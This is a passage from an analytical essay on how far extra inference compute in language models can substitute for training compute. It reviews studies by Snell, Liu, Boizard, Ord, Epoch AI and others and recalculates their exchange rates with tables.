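A more direct way to measure the trade-off is to give two language models the same total compute, spend more of it on model size in one and on generating answers in the other, and compare their scores. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, ran the first such test in which the system had to choose its final answer without a checker that knew the right one. Most of the language-model data that Villalobos and Atkinson fitted came from systems that had such a checker.

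### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues used PaLM 2-S*, a version of Google's PaLM 2, as the small model and tested it on 500 problems from the MATH dataset. They gave the model extra inference compute in two ways.

The first method was revision. They fine-tuned the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, to teach it to improve on its earlier attempts. Its accuracy kept rising in chains longer than those it had trained on. But it also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a verifier or a majority vote had to pick the final answer from the whole chain.

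The second was search, with a process reward model as the verifier. Such a model scores each step of a solution, not just the end. In best-of-N, the model writes N full solutions and the verifier picks one. In beam search, the verifier scores partial solutions, and the model continues only from the best.

The better method depended on how hard the question was. Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers to each question and sorted the questions into five equal bins by the share of answers that were correct. Beam search beat best-of-N on fairly hard questions, but on easy ones it got worse as the budget grew, apparently because it found solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly. Neither method made much progress in the hardest bin. Choosing the best method for each bin roughly matched best-of-N while using a quarter as many samples, for example 16 instead of 64.

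The opponent had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of training data. It answered each question once, always taking the most probable next token. To match the budgets, let the small model have N parameters, D tokens of pretraining data and T tokens of inference over its working life, when it answers each question once. A model with M times the parameters multiplies both costs by M. If the small model may multiply its inference by m, the totals are equal when

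6ND + m · 2NT = M · (6ND + 2NT)

Dividing by 2NT and writing R for T/D, the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens, gives

m = M + 3(M − 1)/R

The first term is what the larger model would have spent on its own answers. The second is the saving on training, spread over every answer. With M = 14 the allowance is 14 + 39/R. Snell and colleagues tried three values of R:

| R | Small model's inference multiplied by | Compute per question, relative to the larger model | Break-even exchange rate |
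|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 18 | 1.10 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 16 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

The third column is the second divided by 14, because the small model uses a fourteenth as much compute per token. The last column gives the exchange rate at which the two budgets balance. The small model's training run is 1.15 OOM smaller, and at R = 0.16 it can use 1.27 OOM more compute per question, so the rate is 1.27/1.15, or 1.10. The true rate for those questions is lower than the figure in the table if the small model wins, and higher if it loses.

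At low R, extra inference generally outperformed the larger model on the three easiest bins and sometimes on the fourth. As R rose, the larger model did better on the harder questions, while extra inference still did better on the easy ones. The exchange rate was therefore about 0.05 or less for the easiest questions and more than 1.1 for the hardest, if any exchange was possible for those. This is why Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are not "1-to-1 exchangeable".

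R depends on how people use the model. A laboratory that generates answers only to train its next model may have an R far below 1. In the earlier example, 300 million people each ask one question a day, which gives an R of about 31 after a year for a model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The small model's allowance is then about 15, barely more than the larger model uses on a single answer.

### How the design affects the result

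Snell and colleagues added parameters without adding data. If they had split the 14-fold increase evenly, the larger model would have had 3.7 times the parameters and 3.7 times the data, and would have used less compute at inference. The small model's allowance would then be 3.7 + 39/R, which is 247 at R = 0.16 but only 5.5 at R = 22. Their design therefore favours extra inference when a model is heavily used. The balanced model might also have been more accurate, depending on how much data PaLM 2-S* had seen. If PaLM 2-S* was already overtrained, adding only parameters may have been the better choice. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* addresses this problem by choosing model size, training data and number of samples together.

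The larger model also got only one attempt per question, which favours the small model most when R is low. If the larger model had drawn four samples per question at R = 0.16, matching that budget would have raised the small model's allowance only from 258 to 300, since nearly all the compute goes into pretraining. So 15% more compute would have provided a stronger baseline in the setting where extra inference did best.

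Snell and colleagues left the 2,048 samples used to sort the questions out of the compute budget for simplicity, though this is eight times the largest search budget of 256. They noted that a real system would have to account for this compute or reuse the samples in its search. In the matched comparison, they also sorted the questions using the correct answers, which a deployed system would not have. Sorting by the verifier's scores gave similar results in their other tests, except at high budgets. Because the bins rank questions by the small model's own success, they bias the comparison in its favor on "easy" questions and against it on "hard" ones.

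The small model had a verifier and a revision procedure trained for this kind of problem, while the larger one was a base model. The formula leaves out the compute for that training and for running the verifier. If the verifier is as large as the small model, it takes about as much compute to read a token as the model takes to write one, so checking every sample halves the number the budget allows, from 258 to 129.

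The methods were crude in other ways that hurt the small model. For example, Snell and colleagues never combined revisions with tree search. But most of the design choices favour extra inference, so the small model's losses on hard questions are stronger evidence than its wins on easy ones, at least for 2024 methods.

### Very small models with search

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, widened the size gap between models to a factor of 135 and more. In most experiments, they drew up to 256 samples from small models in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They chose the search method to suit the model, the verifier and the problem's difficulty. They tested the models on MATH-500, which contains the 500 problems Snell and colleagues used, and on AIME24, which contains 30 much harder problems from a 2024 American competition.

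| Small model with search | MATH-500 | AIME24 | Larger model, one answer | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (512 samples) | 72.2% | 10.0% | Llama 3.1 405B | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.6% | 30.0% | Llama 3.1 405B | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 76.4% | 10.0% | GPT-4o | 74.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 95.2% | 83.3% | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 79.8% |

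The 1B model's win, which gives the paper its title, was by four problems out of 500, and the model lost clearly on AIME24. The 3B model led by two problems on AIME24.

Liu and colleagues calculated that the 3B model used less compute than the 405B model for both pretraining (1.62 × 10²³ FLOP against 3.65 × 10²⁵) and inference (3.07 × 10¹⁷ FLOP against 4.25 × 10¹⁷), which would mean that the smaller model did not trade extra test-time compute for its savings in training. But they followed Snell and colleagues in leaving out the compute used by the verifiers, which had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters.

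The correction can be large. Suppose the verifier reads every generated token once and was pretrained on as much data as Liu and colleagues assume for a 7B Qwen model. With a 7B verifier, the small system needs 2.4 times the larger model's inference compute and 1/40 of its training compute, a rate of about 0.2. With a 72B verifier, it needs 18 times the inference compute and 1/4.6 of the training compute, a rate of about 1.9. A developer who already has the verifier can ignore its training compute, but an estimate of the whole system's training compute has to include it.

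Liu and colleagues' comparison with DeepSeek-R1 needs a different correction. Their figures are consistent with counting all 671 billion of its parameters, but DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion for each token. On that count, its pretraining took about 4 times as much compute as the 7B model's, not 79 times. The 7B model used about 3.7 times as much inference compute as DeepSeek-R1, which gives an exchange rate of about 0.9 before adding the verifier. The 7B model was also trained on 800,000 reasoning samples that DeepSeek-R1 helped to produce, so its score depends partly on the larger model's training.

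Qwen2.5 0.5B with search scored 76.4% on MATH-500, while the 7B model, which is 14 times larger, scored 76.8% answering once. Search also helped larger models, raising the 7B model's score to 91.0%, but the gains were smaller for stronger models.

The results also depended heavily on the verifier. With some of the ready-made verifiers Liu and colleagues used, search did worse than a majority vote. For small models, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, while for 72B models best-of-N was better at every difficulty level. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, generating over 30 billion tokens, and also found no method that was best everywhere. A rate measured with one fixed method is therefore probably too high, since a better method would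 need less inference compute.

On AIME24, search did not make up for a lack of reasoning training. Qwen2.5 7B scored 36.7% using search with a 72B verifier, while the distilled 7B model scored 63.3% without search. On MATH-500 their scores were close, at 91.0% and 92.4%.

### Training to reason or training a larger model

Models trained on reasoning write much longer answers, so comparing them with ordinary models of the same size ignores the extra compute. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, asked whether that compute would be better used in a larger model that answers directly.

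A single teacher model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, generated the training data. It can reason before answering or reply at once, and it produced both kinds of output for each prompt. Separate copies of Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, were then trained on each kind. Because the prompts and the teacher were the same, the format of the training data was the only planned difference. The main training set had 1.3 million examples. The students were tested on 18 benchmarks, and three language models voted on whether each answer was correct.

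At equal size, reasoning usually won. The table gives average scores in two of the groups of tasks:

| Task and training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended maths, direct answers | 17.7 | 24.1 | 39.9 | 45.0 | 53.6 |
| Open-ended maths, reasoning | 22.4 | 43.7 | 55.4 | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| General multiple choice, direct answers | 49.6 | 65.2 | 72.0 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
| General multiple choice, reasoning | 43.5 | 65.0 | 75.6 | 84.2 | 90.4 |

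At equal compute, reasoning's advantage mostly disappeared. In most comparisons, direct-answer models were on or near the efficient frontier, the best score for a given amount of compute. Reasoning models reached it only on open-ended tasks and with at least 7 billion parameters. Subject mattered much less than format. When Boizard and colleagues compared open-ended and multiple-choice tests within law, programming and physics, reasoning was competitive on the open-ended tests and inefficient on the multiple-choice ones.

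These results give rough exchange rates, assuming that Qwen2.5 models of all sizes had the same amount of pretraining data. On open-ended maths, the 3B reasoning model slightly beat the 14B direct-answer model. It has 4.7 times fewer parameters, but reasoning answers on such tasks were about 7 times as long, so each answer took about 1.5 times as much compute, a rate of about 0.3. On a multiple-choice programming test, a 3B reasoning model needed about 10 times the inference compute of a 7B direct-answer model with similar accuracy, a rate of about 2.7. Long reasoning may be so inefficient there because multiple-choice questions have short answers that a larger model can often give at once.

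Small reasoning models also wasted tokens, because they gave more wrong answers and wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones. Cutting long answers short did not help, because the loss in accuracy offset the compute saved.

Boizard and colleagues counted only fine-tuning as training compute and excluded the pretraining of the base models. By that measure, a 7B direct-answer model took a fifth of the training compute of a 3B reasoning model with similar accuracy on general multiple-choice tasks. But assuming the reasoning examples averaged 5,000 tokens, fine-tuning the 7B model on all of them would take about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain it. Their comparison suits a developer who can download a base model of any size for free. Reasoning would be much more attractive to a laboratory that has to pretrain the larger model itself.

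Their account of training compute is also inconsistent. They say in one place that no reasoning model of any size matches a direct-answer model with equal training compute, and in another that reasoning models with at least 7 billion parameters reach the frontier on open-ended tasks. The finding about format is better supported, and they report that their main results held with a second teacher and with Gemma 3 students. They did not test students above 14 billion parameters or models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

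A developer can train a model on both direct answers and reasoning. When Boizard and colleagues trained on direct answers first and then on reasoning, they got most of the benefit with reasoning as a quarter of the examples. When they shuffled the two together with less than half reasoning, the models improved at maths and still wrote short answers.

### Stopping a training run early

Models of different sizes differ in compute per token as well as in training compute. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing earlier and later checkpoints (saved copies) of the same model. Every checkpoint uses the same compute per token, so the exchange rate is the same whether test-time compute is counted in samples or in FLOP.

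The main example is TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, tested on short programming problems from HumanEval. With eight samples per problem, an early checkpoint trained with 92% less compute matched the finished model's score with one sample. This replaces 1.12 orders of magnitude of training compute with 0.90 of inference compute, a rate of 0.8 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training. The checkpoint's score is pass@8, which assumes that tests can identify a correct program. The finished model did better than the checkpoint when it also had eight samples.

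Amer and colleagues also tested Pythia models after 80,000 and 143,000 training steps, with up to 64 samples at each checkpoint. Their scores allow a fairer comparison, in which both checkpoints use several samples. The table gives an interpolated estimate of how many samples the earlier checkpoint needs to match the later one's score with 16 samples. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Model | HumanEval: samples needed | HumanEval: rate | GSM8K: samples needed | GSM8K: rate |
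|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 53 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 0.04 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 31 | 1.1 | 16.7 | 0.07 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 28 | 1.0 | 16.8 | 0.09 |

The GSM8K rates are near zero because the last 63,000 training steps taught the models almost nothing about these problems, not because sampling is especially powerful there. Even at the end of training, single answers were right less than 3% of the time, and many of the successes with more samples may be lucky guesses at a number. The HumanEval rates are more informative but still rough, because they cover a cut in training of only 0.25 OOM and pass rates between 7% and 17%. The single-answer scores are rougher still, with the 2.8B model scoring 8.5% at the earlier checkpoint and 6.7% at the end.

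An early checkpoint may also understate what a short training run can do. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the model. A run planned to be short would include that phase, but an early checkpoint comes before it. The true rates could therefore be lower than those in the table.

As with model size, the saving lasts only until the extra inference uses it up. Amer and colleagues calculated this limit assuming that a training token takes six times as much compute as an inference token. With the usual counts of 6N per training token and 2N per inference token, the factor is three, which halves their limit. In one of their examples, training stops after 40% of a 3-trillion-token run, and the model then uses eight times the inference compute. With a factor of three, this saves compute for up to about 750 million answers of 1,024 tokens, rather than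 the 1.5 billion that a factor of six gives.

### Equal inference compute

Other experiments match only inference compute and treat training compute as already spent. If a small model does as well as a larger one at equal inference compute, it has made up for the larger model's extra training without using more inference compute, so the exchange rate is zero.

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters produce up to 1,024 translations of each text, and a verifier of 0.5 billion parameters chose one. At equal inference compute, counting the verifier, larger models generally gave better translations. But the 14B model with about eight translations per text matched or beat the 72B model with one on several automatic measures, while using slightly less compute.

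Eight outputs from a 14B model would normally take more compute than one from a 72B model. Here they can take less, because the model processes the prompt only once however many translations it writes. Excluding the verifier's compute, eight translations from the 14B model take less compute than one from the 72B model when the prompt is more than 0.7 times as long as the translation. For 16 translations, the prompt must be more than 2.6 times as long as the translation. On a task with short questions and long answers, the 14B model would take more compute.

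Human ratings give less support. Four bilingual raters scored 50 English–Japanese passages for each model, but only for runs that generated one translation or 1,024. With 1,024 translations, the 14B model scored 69.8, about the same as the 72B model's 69.4 with one, but used up to 200 times the compute. With 1,024 translations, the 3B model scored only 62.2 and the 72B model 74.6. In Icelandic, in which the models were weak, the verifier rewarded translations that mixed in words from other languages, and the learned quality measures didn't detect the fault either.

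Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Kinetics* that even a fair count of FLOP overstates the efficiency of small models. For each new token, a model must fetch stored data about all the earlier ones, and with long reasoning this can take more time than the arithmetic. Small models store a lot of this data for their size. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 0.6B stores 3.5 gigabytes and Qwen3 32B stores 8, although the larger model has over 50 times as many parameters.

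One study tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on AIME24, varying either the length of reasoning or the number of samples. When it counted only FLOP, every model size was the best choice at some budget, and sampling from small models reached high accuracy with the least compute if a perfect checker picked the answer. When it also counted memory access, based on the specifications of Nvidia's B200 chip, the 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models even at accuracies below 40%. Below about 14 billion parameters, a larger model was a better use of the budget than more samples or longer reasoning. This threshold varies between model families, and was about 7 billion for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

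## Observations of deployed reasoning models

The companies that own the strongest language models publish scores but few details of training. An outside researcher can run such a model at several levels of effort and count its tokens to measure how its score changes with test-time compute. The exchange rate also depends on the effect of training compute, which is harder to measure. Boizard and colleagues could train two student models on the same prompts with the same teacher, but nobody outside OpenAI can retrain its models with a tenth of the compute. Outsiders have to estimate the effect from charts that developers release, or compare finished models that differ in much besides compute.

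### The two o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, which learned through reinforcement learning (RL) to write a long chain of thought before answering. The announcement plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, with one answer per problem. One plot shows accuracy against the compute spent on RL, and the other shows it against the compute spent on answering. In both, the points lie close to a rising straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, which OpenAI left without numbers.

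In October 2025 Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compared the two slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* He judged that each chart covers almost exactly 2 OOM of compute:

| Compute increased 100 times | AIME accuracy | Points per OOM | Odds of a right answer multiplied by, per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 2 |
| Inference compute | about 20% to 80% | 30 | 4 |

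The last column uses odds because accuracy has to flatten near 0% and 100%, which can distort the comparison. Going from 20% to 80% takes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. Going from 33% to 66% takes them from about 1:2 to 2:1, a factor of 4. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 4 is half as large as a factor of 16, so the RL slope is half the inference slope by this measure too. The exchange rate is therefore 0.5, meaning that after a tenfold cut in RL compute, about three times as much inference compute restores the score. Ord expresses the same rate as 10,000 times more RL compute to match 100 times more inference.

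The inference slope is fairly typical. Ord found about the same rise, from 20% to 80% with 100 times the compute, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. For other combinations of model and benchmark, scores level off earlier or rise more slowly.

The slope also covers only longer thinking, but a model can use more test-time compute in other ways, such as sampling many answers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with one answer each, 83% with a majority vote over 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. Those 3 OOM of samples multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 4.4, or 1.6 per OOM, compared with 4 per OOM for longer thinking. Matching one OOM of training compute therefore takes about 1.4 OOM of extra samples, compared with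 0.5 OOM of longer thinking, though sampling started from a high score and depended on an imperfect scoring function.

Both rates concern RL compute, which at first was a tiny part of training compute. Ord suggests, as an illustration, that the step from o1 to its successor o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute for pretraining. Removing that step would save 0.04 OOM of total training compute and require 0.5 OOM more inference, a rate of about 13. The table repeats the calculation for larger amounts of RL:

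| RL compute before a tenfold increase, relative to pretraining | Total training compute grows by | Inference OOM per OOM of total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09 times | 13 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 times | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5.5 times | 0.7 |
| 10 | 9.2 times | 0.5 |

So a single slope on the o1 chart is consistent with inference being a terrible substitute for training or a very good one, depending on how much RL the developer has already done. A chart from the July 2025 launch of xAI's Grok 4 suggested that its RL compute had caught up with pretraining, which would put it in the third row. (Ord also extends his comparison to pretraining itself, by combining it with Jones's rate from Hex.)

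### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI showed a longer training curve when it launched o3. The axis label did not specify the kind of compute, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* gives good reason to think it was RL compute. The first version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25% on AIME, which would be very unlikely if that were its total training compute. Ord reads the curve as rising from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, the last of which is the step from o1 to o3. This is 15.5 percentage points per order of magnitude, close to the 16.5 on the earlier chart.

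His next check compares finished models at equal numbers of tokens. If 10 times the RL compute is worth half an order of magnitude of inference, o3 should match o1 with about a third of the tokens, and it does on OpenAI's chart. GPT-5 also matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on GPQA Diamond (the hardest questions in the GPQA science set) and on SWE-bench (a set of software repair tasks).

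The GPT-5 comparison doesn't establish an exchange rate, because Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute. He observes that the threefold gap would fit another tenfold increase, but the size of that increase is an assumption. The o3 comparison uses a reported tenfold increase, but its estimate of RL's benefit includes the effects of everything else that changed between the two models. The base model may be one of those changes, since o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Ord acknowledged this problem in an earlier essay, where he wrote that using public models would inflate the apparent benefit of RL. If it does, the rate at a fixed number of tokens is below 0.5.

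A comparison of this kind also requires results from both models at overlapping amounts of inference compute. Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) describes a chart of ARC-AGI results that lacks this overlap. o1 reached 32% and o3 reached 88%, but o3's highest-compute setting used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1's low setting, and OpenAI had also tuned that o3 for the benchmark. The chart has no o1 and o3 results at the same inference compute, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training.

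He also warns against reading much into the straightness of o1's line. Repeated sampling from models without reasoning training also gives nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80% when compute is on a logarithmic axis, so a straight line for o1 doesn't show that it uses extra compute more effectively than sampling does.

### Longer answers during training

Ord connects the halved slope for RL compute with how little a model learns from each RL attempt, which is less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as it learns from predicting the next token. A constant penalty of any size would only shift the curve sideways, so the penalty must grow as training goes on to reduce the slope.

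While DeepSeek trained R1 with RL, its answers lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If compute per step is proportional to answer length, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If accuracy also gains as much from each OOM of steps as from each OOM of inference compute, the training slope, plotted against compute, is exactly half the inference slope. More generally, if length grows as the number of steps to the power k, the training slope is the inference slope divided by k + 1.

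The same arithmetic also supports the view that RL raises accuracy mostly by making answers longer. Under these assumptions, answer length grows as the square root of RL compute, or half an OOM per OOM. Longer answers alone raise accuracy by 30 points per OOM on the o1 chart. If o1 was free to write longer answers as its training progressed, the extra length would account for 15 of the 16.5 points gained per OOM of RL compute on the training chart. Better reasoning at a given length would account for only the remaining 1.5 points.

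These accounts lead to opposite advice about capping answer length. A cap should make the curve steeper if long answers merely make training steps use more compute, but it would remove the gain if long answers are the source of it. OpenAI evaluated o1 at its maximal test-time setting unless it specified otherwise, but that setting doesn't fix the number of tokens, so the charts don't show which account is right. The comparison of o1 and o3 at equal token counts suggests some real gain at fixed length, although other things also changed between the two models.

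### Missing numbers and a changing slope

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument but doubts his number, because OpenAI had removed the figures from the axes, the charts have few points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Ord had already partly addressed the missing figures in a later version of his essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which reproduces a 2025 edition of the o1 charts with relative compute printed on the axes. The labels confirm the 100-fold span, but they don't add any data points or show what OpenAI held constant.

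The more serious objection is that the slope of RL can change with the algorithm. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which an improved algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common method that scores each answer against others to the same question. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it does not directly correct Ord's figure, but it does show how much the figure could change. Doubling the RL slope while the inference slope stayed the same would raise the exchange rate from 0.5 to 1. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small fraction of training costs, and later models have probably benefited from better and more varied training tasks.

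Epoch AI agrees with Ord that, for a task the model can already solve with enough inference, extra inference often takes less compute than extra RL. But RL also lets a model solve tasks that the earlier model could not solve with any amount of test-time compute. Those tasks have no exchange rate between training and test-time compute, and an average score on a benchmark such as AIME hides them.

A rate of about 0.5 describes OpenAI's mathematics results from o1 to o3 reasonably well, but it is not a safe assumption for the RL methods of 2026 or for tasks without a checkable answer.

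### Where the tenfold gain comes from

Another way to measure the value of reasoning is by how much more pretraining a model without it would need to perform as well. Articles on compute policy, including Fernando Ruiloba Portilla's 2026 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), often give a factor of ten. The figure comes from Anson Ho and Arden Berg's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which Epoch AI published in August 2025.

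A reasoning model's compute-equivalent gain is an estimate of how many times more training compute its non-reasoning counterpart would have needed to match its benchmark score. To calculate it, an S-curve is fitted to the scores of one developer's non-reasoning models against training compute. The training compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score is then divided by the counterpart's training compute. For o1 and its likely predecessor GPT-4o, the gain on GPQA Diamond was about 9. Across GPQA, hard problems from MATH, and a mock AIME, estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic models ranged from 1 to 100, centred around 10.

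The tenfold figure reflects longer outputs as well as reasoning training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ho and Berg assume was its base model, and extended thinking multiplied that by a further 10 to 20. They attribute about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to training and half to extended thinking.

That split implies a rough exchange rate. The inference side of the estimate is unusually clean because the same network produced both sets of answers. On a log scale, half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3, or 0.5 OOM of pretraining. Extended thinking achieved it with 1.0 to 1.3 OOM more tokens, so the rate is 2 to 2.6 OOM of tokens per OOM of pretraining. The size of the gain is uncertain, and if the true gain were 100-fold, the rate would be half as high.

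Ord disputes the even split in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. Even with thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much as its presumed base model, and Ho and Berg had counted the benefit of that as training. Ord instead drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different token counts and measured how far below it the base model fell. That distance is the gain from training at an equal number of tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line:

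| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The 28-point gain on MATH from longer answers took 30 times as many tokens, or 19 points per order of magnitude. At that slope, the 6 points from training equal the gain from about doubling answer length. The share of the mock AIME gain attributed to longer answers is probably too high, because the base model scored so close to zero that a straight line is unreliable there, but Ord found that training still accounted for the smaller part when he fitted an S-curve. His method separates the two effects better. RL still matters, because the base model had not learned to use chains of thought 30 times longer.

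Ho and Berg list further reasons for caution. They fit their S-curve to models of different ages, so it includes gains that came from better pretraining methods rather than compute. This makes the curve too steep and the estimated compute-equivalent gain too low. They lacked the data to fit curves for most other developers. The benefit also varied by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with its largest thinking budget was four times as high on mock AIME as on GPQA. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks where Ho and Berg could pair them with ordinary models.

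### Public scores grouped by training compute

Ruiloba Portilla tried to estimate an exchange rate from many models. He took scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial and open models, and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He sorted the runs by training compute into bands half an order of magnitude wide, then split each band into eight groups by the number of tokens used. For each group he averaged the ten best scores. Joining the averages gives one curve of score against tokens for each level of training compute, and a horizontal line through the curves shows how many tokens each level needs to reach the same score.

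On GPQA Diamond, he compared how many tokens models needed to score 0.70. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 OOM, which would be a factor of 25, but the two counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 OOM. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy. His data therefore imply a rate of about 1.2 OOM of tokens per OOM of training compute. The rate would be lower in FLOP if the models trained with less compute are also smaller, as they usually are.

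The corrected figure is still within the range of 1 to 2 that he takes from Villalobos and Atkinson. He found a similar rate on a test of reasoning over long documents, where models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with ten times as much compute.

A crude cross-check gives a similar rate. Epoch AI found that GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 points per OOM of training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 15 points when its answers grew by somewhat more than 1 OOM in tokens. Dividing the first slope by the second gives a rate of at least 0.8 OOM of tokens per OOM of training compute.

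None of these comparisons isolates compute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Two models in half-OOM bands that start 1 OOM apart can differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM, so a token gap of 1.16 OOM is compatible with rates from 0.8 to 2.3. Training compute for most closed models is also an outside estimate, and Ruiloba Portilla warns that the errors are large enough to affect the result.

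Release date is a bigger problem. A model that reaches 0.70 with 10²⁴ FLOP and a lot of tokens is probably a recent reasoning model, while one that does it with 10²⁵ FLOP and few tokens may be an older model that answers briefly. The token counts are consistent with this. If they cover a single pass through the benchmark's 198 questions, the averages are about 8,100 and 560 tokens per question. The smaller training run would then have benefited from later methods. If the models in the lower band are a year newer, and better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year (the Epoch AI estimate that Ord uses), the effective gap in training is 0.5 OOM instead of 1, and the rate is 2.2 instead of 1.2.

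Progress can reduce token counts just as quickly. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. This reduction of 0.9 OOM in eight months is nearly as large as the gap Ruiloba Portilla attributes to a tenfold difference in training.

Comparing the top ten models in each group also introduces selection bias, because a group with more models will have a better top ten even if compute makes no difference. Small models are often trained on answers from large ones, but their recorded training compute excludes the large models' compute. For example, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI estimates that Nemotron's RL stage used about 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of what R1's used, but Nvidia had first trained Nemotron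 on data that R1 generated.

The flattening that Ruiloba Portilla saw at high token counts also comes from comparing different models. He found it in every half-year of releases and took it as a limit on what inference can add for a given amount of training, but some of the models that generate the most tokens may simply be wordy. Finding the limit for one model requires running it at increasing inference budgets. Artificial Analysis has published runs of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models at different effort settings, which Ruiloba Portilla examined separately.

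His estimate is best read as a description of the models on the market at the time. Those with a tenth of the training compute typically used about 14 times as many tokens to reach that score. A developer who cut one model's training compute tenfold should not expect the same ratio.

### Five models on one budget

Fixing the inference budget in advance removes some of these difficulties. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) reported such a test on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved that August. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

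A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Luck is a poor explanation for Astra solving two problems that its rivals did not, because Astra solved them repeatedly. It solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four, and each solution cost less than $300. A model of equal ability would be unlikely to fail at both. A single success on each problem would have been weak evidence, since if Astra and one of its rivals were equally able, Astra would get both successes about a quarter of the time.

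In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol equal budgets in dollars, but they later had to correct Astra's costs. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so they had used Sol's. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that reached the limit had actually spent $545 to $572. They recalculated every cost and threw out Astra's third solution, which had cost $405. The uncorrected results are still useful here because they compare the models at roughly equal token allowances, with three solutions for Astra and none for Sol.

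This is good evidence that Astra gets more from a given budget than the other four models, but it can't be converted into an exchange rate without knowing how much training compute each model had and how much inference the older models would need to catch up. A model that scores zero at $300 might succeed at $1,000 or might never succeed. A model may also find a correct argument but exhaust the budget while formalising it in Lean.

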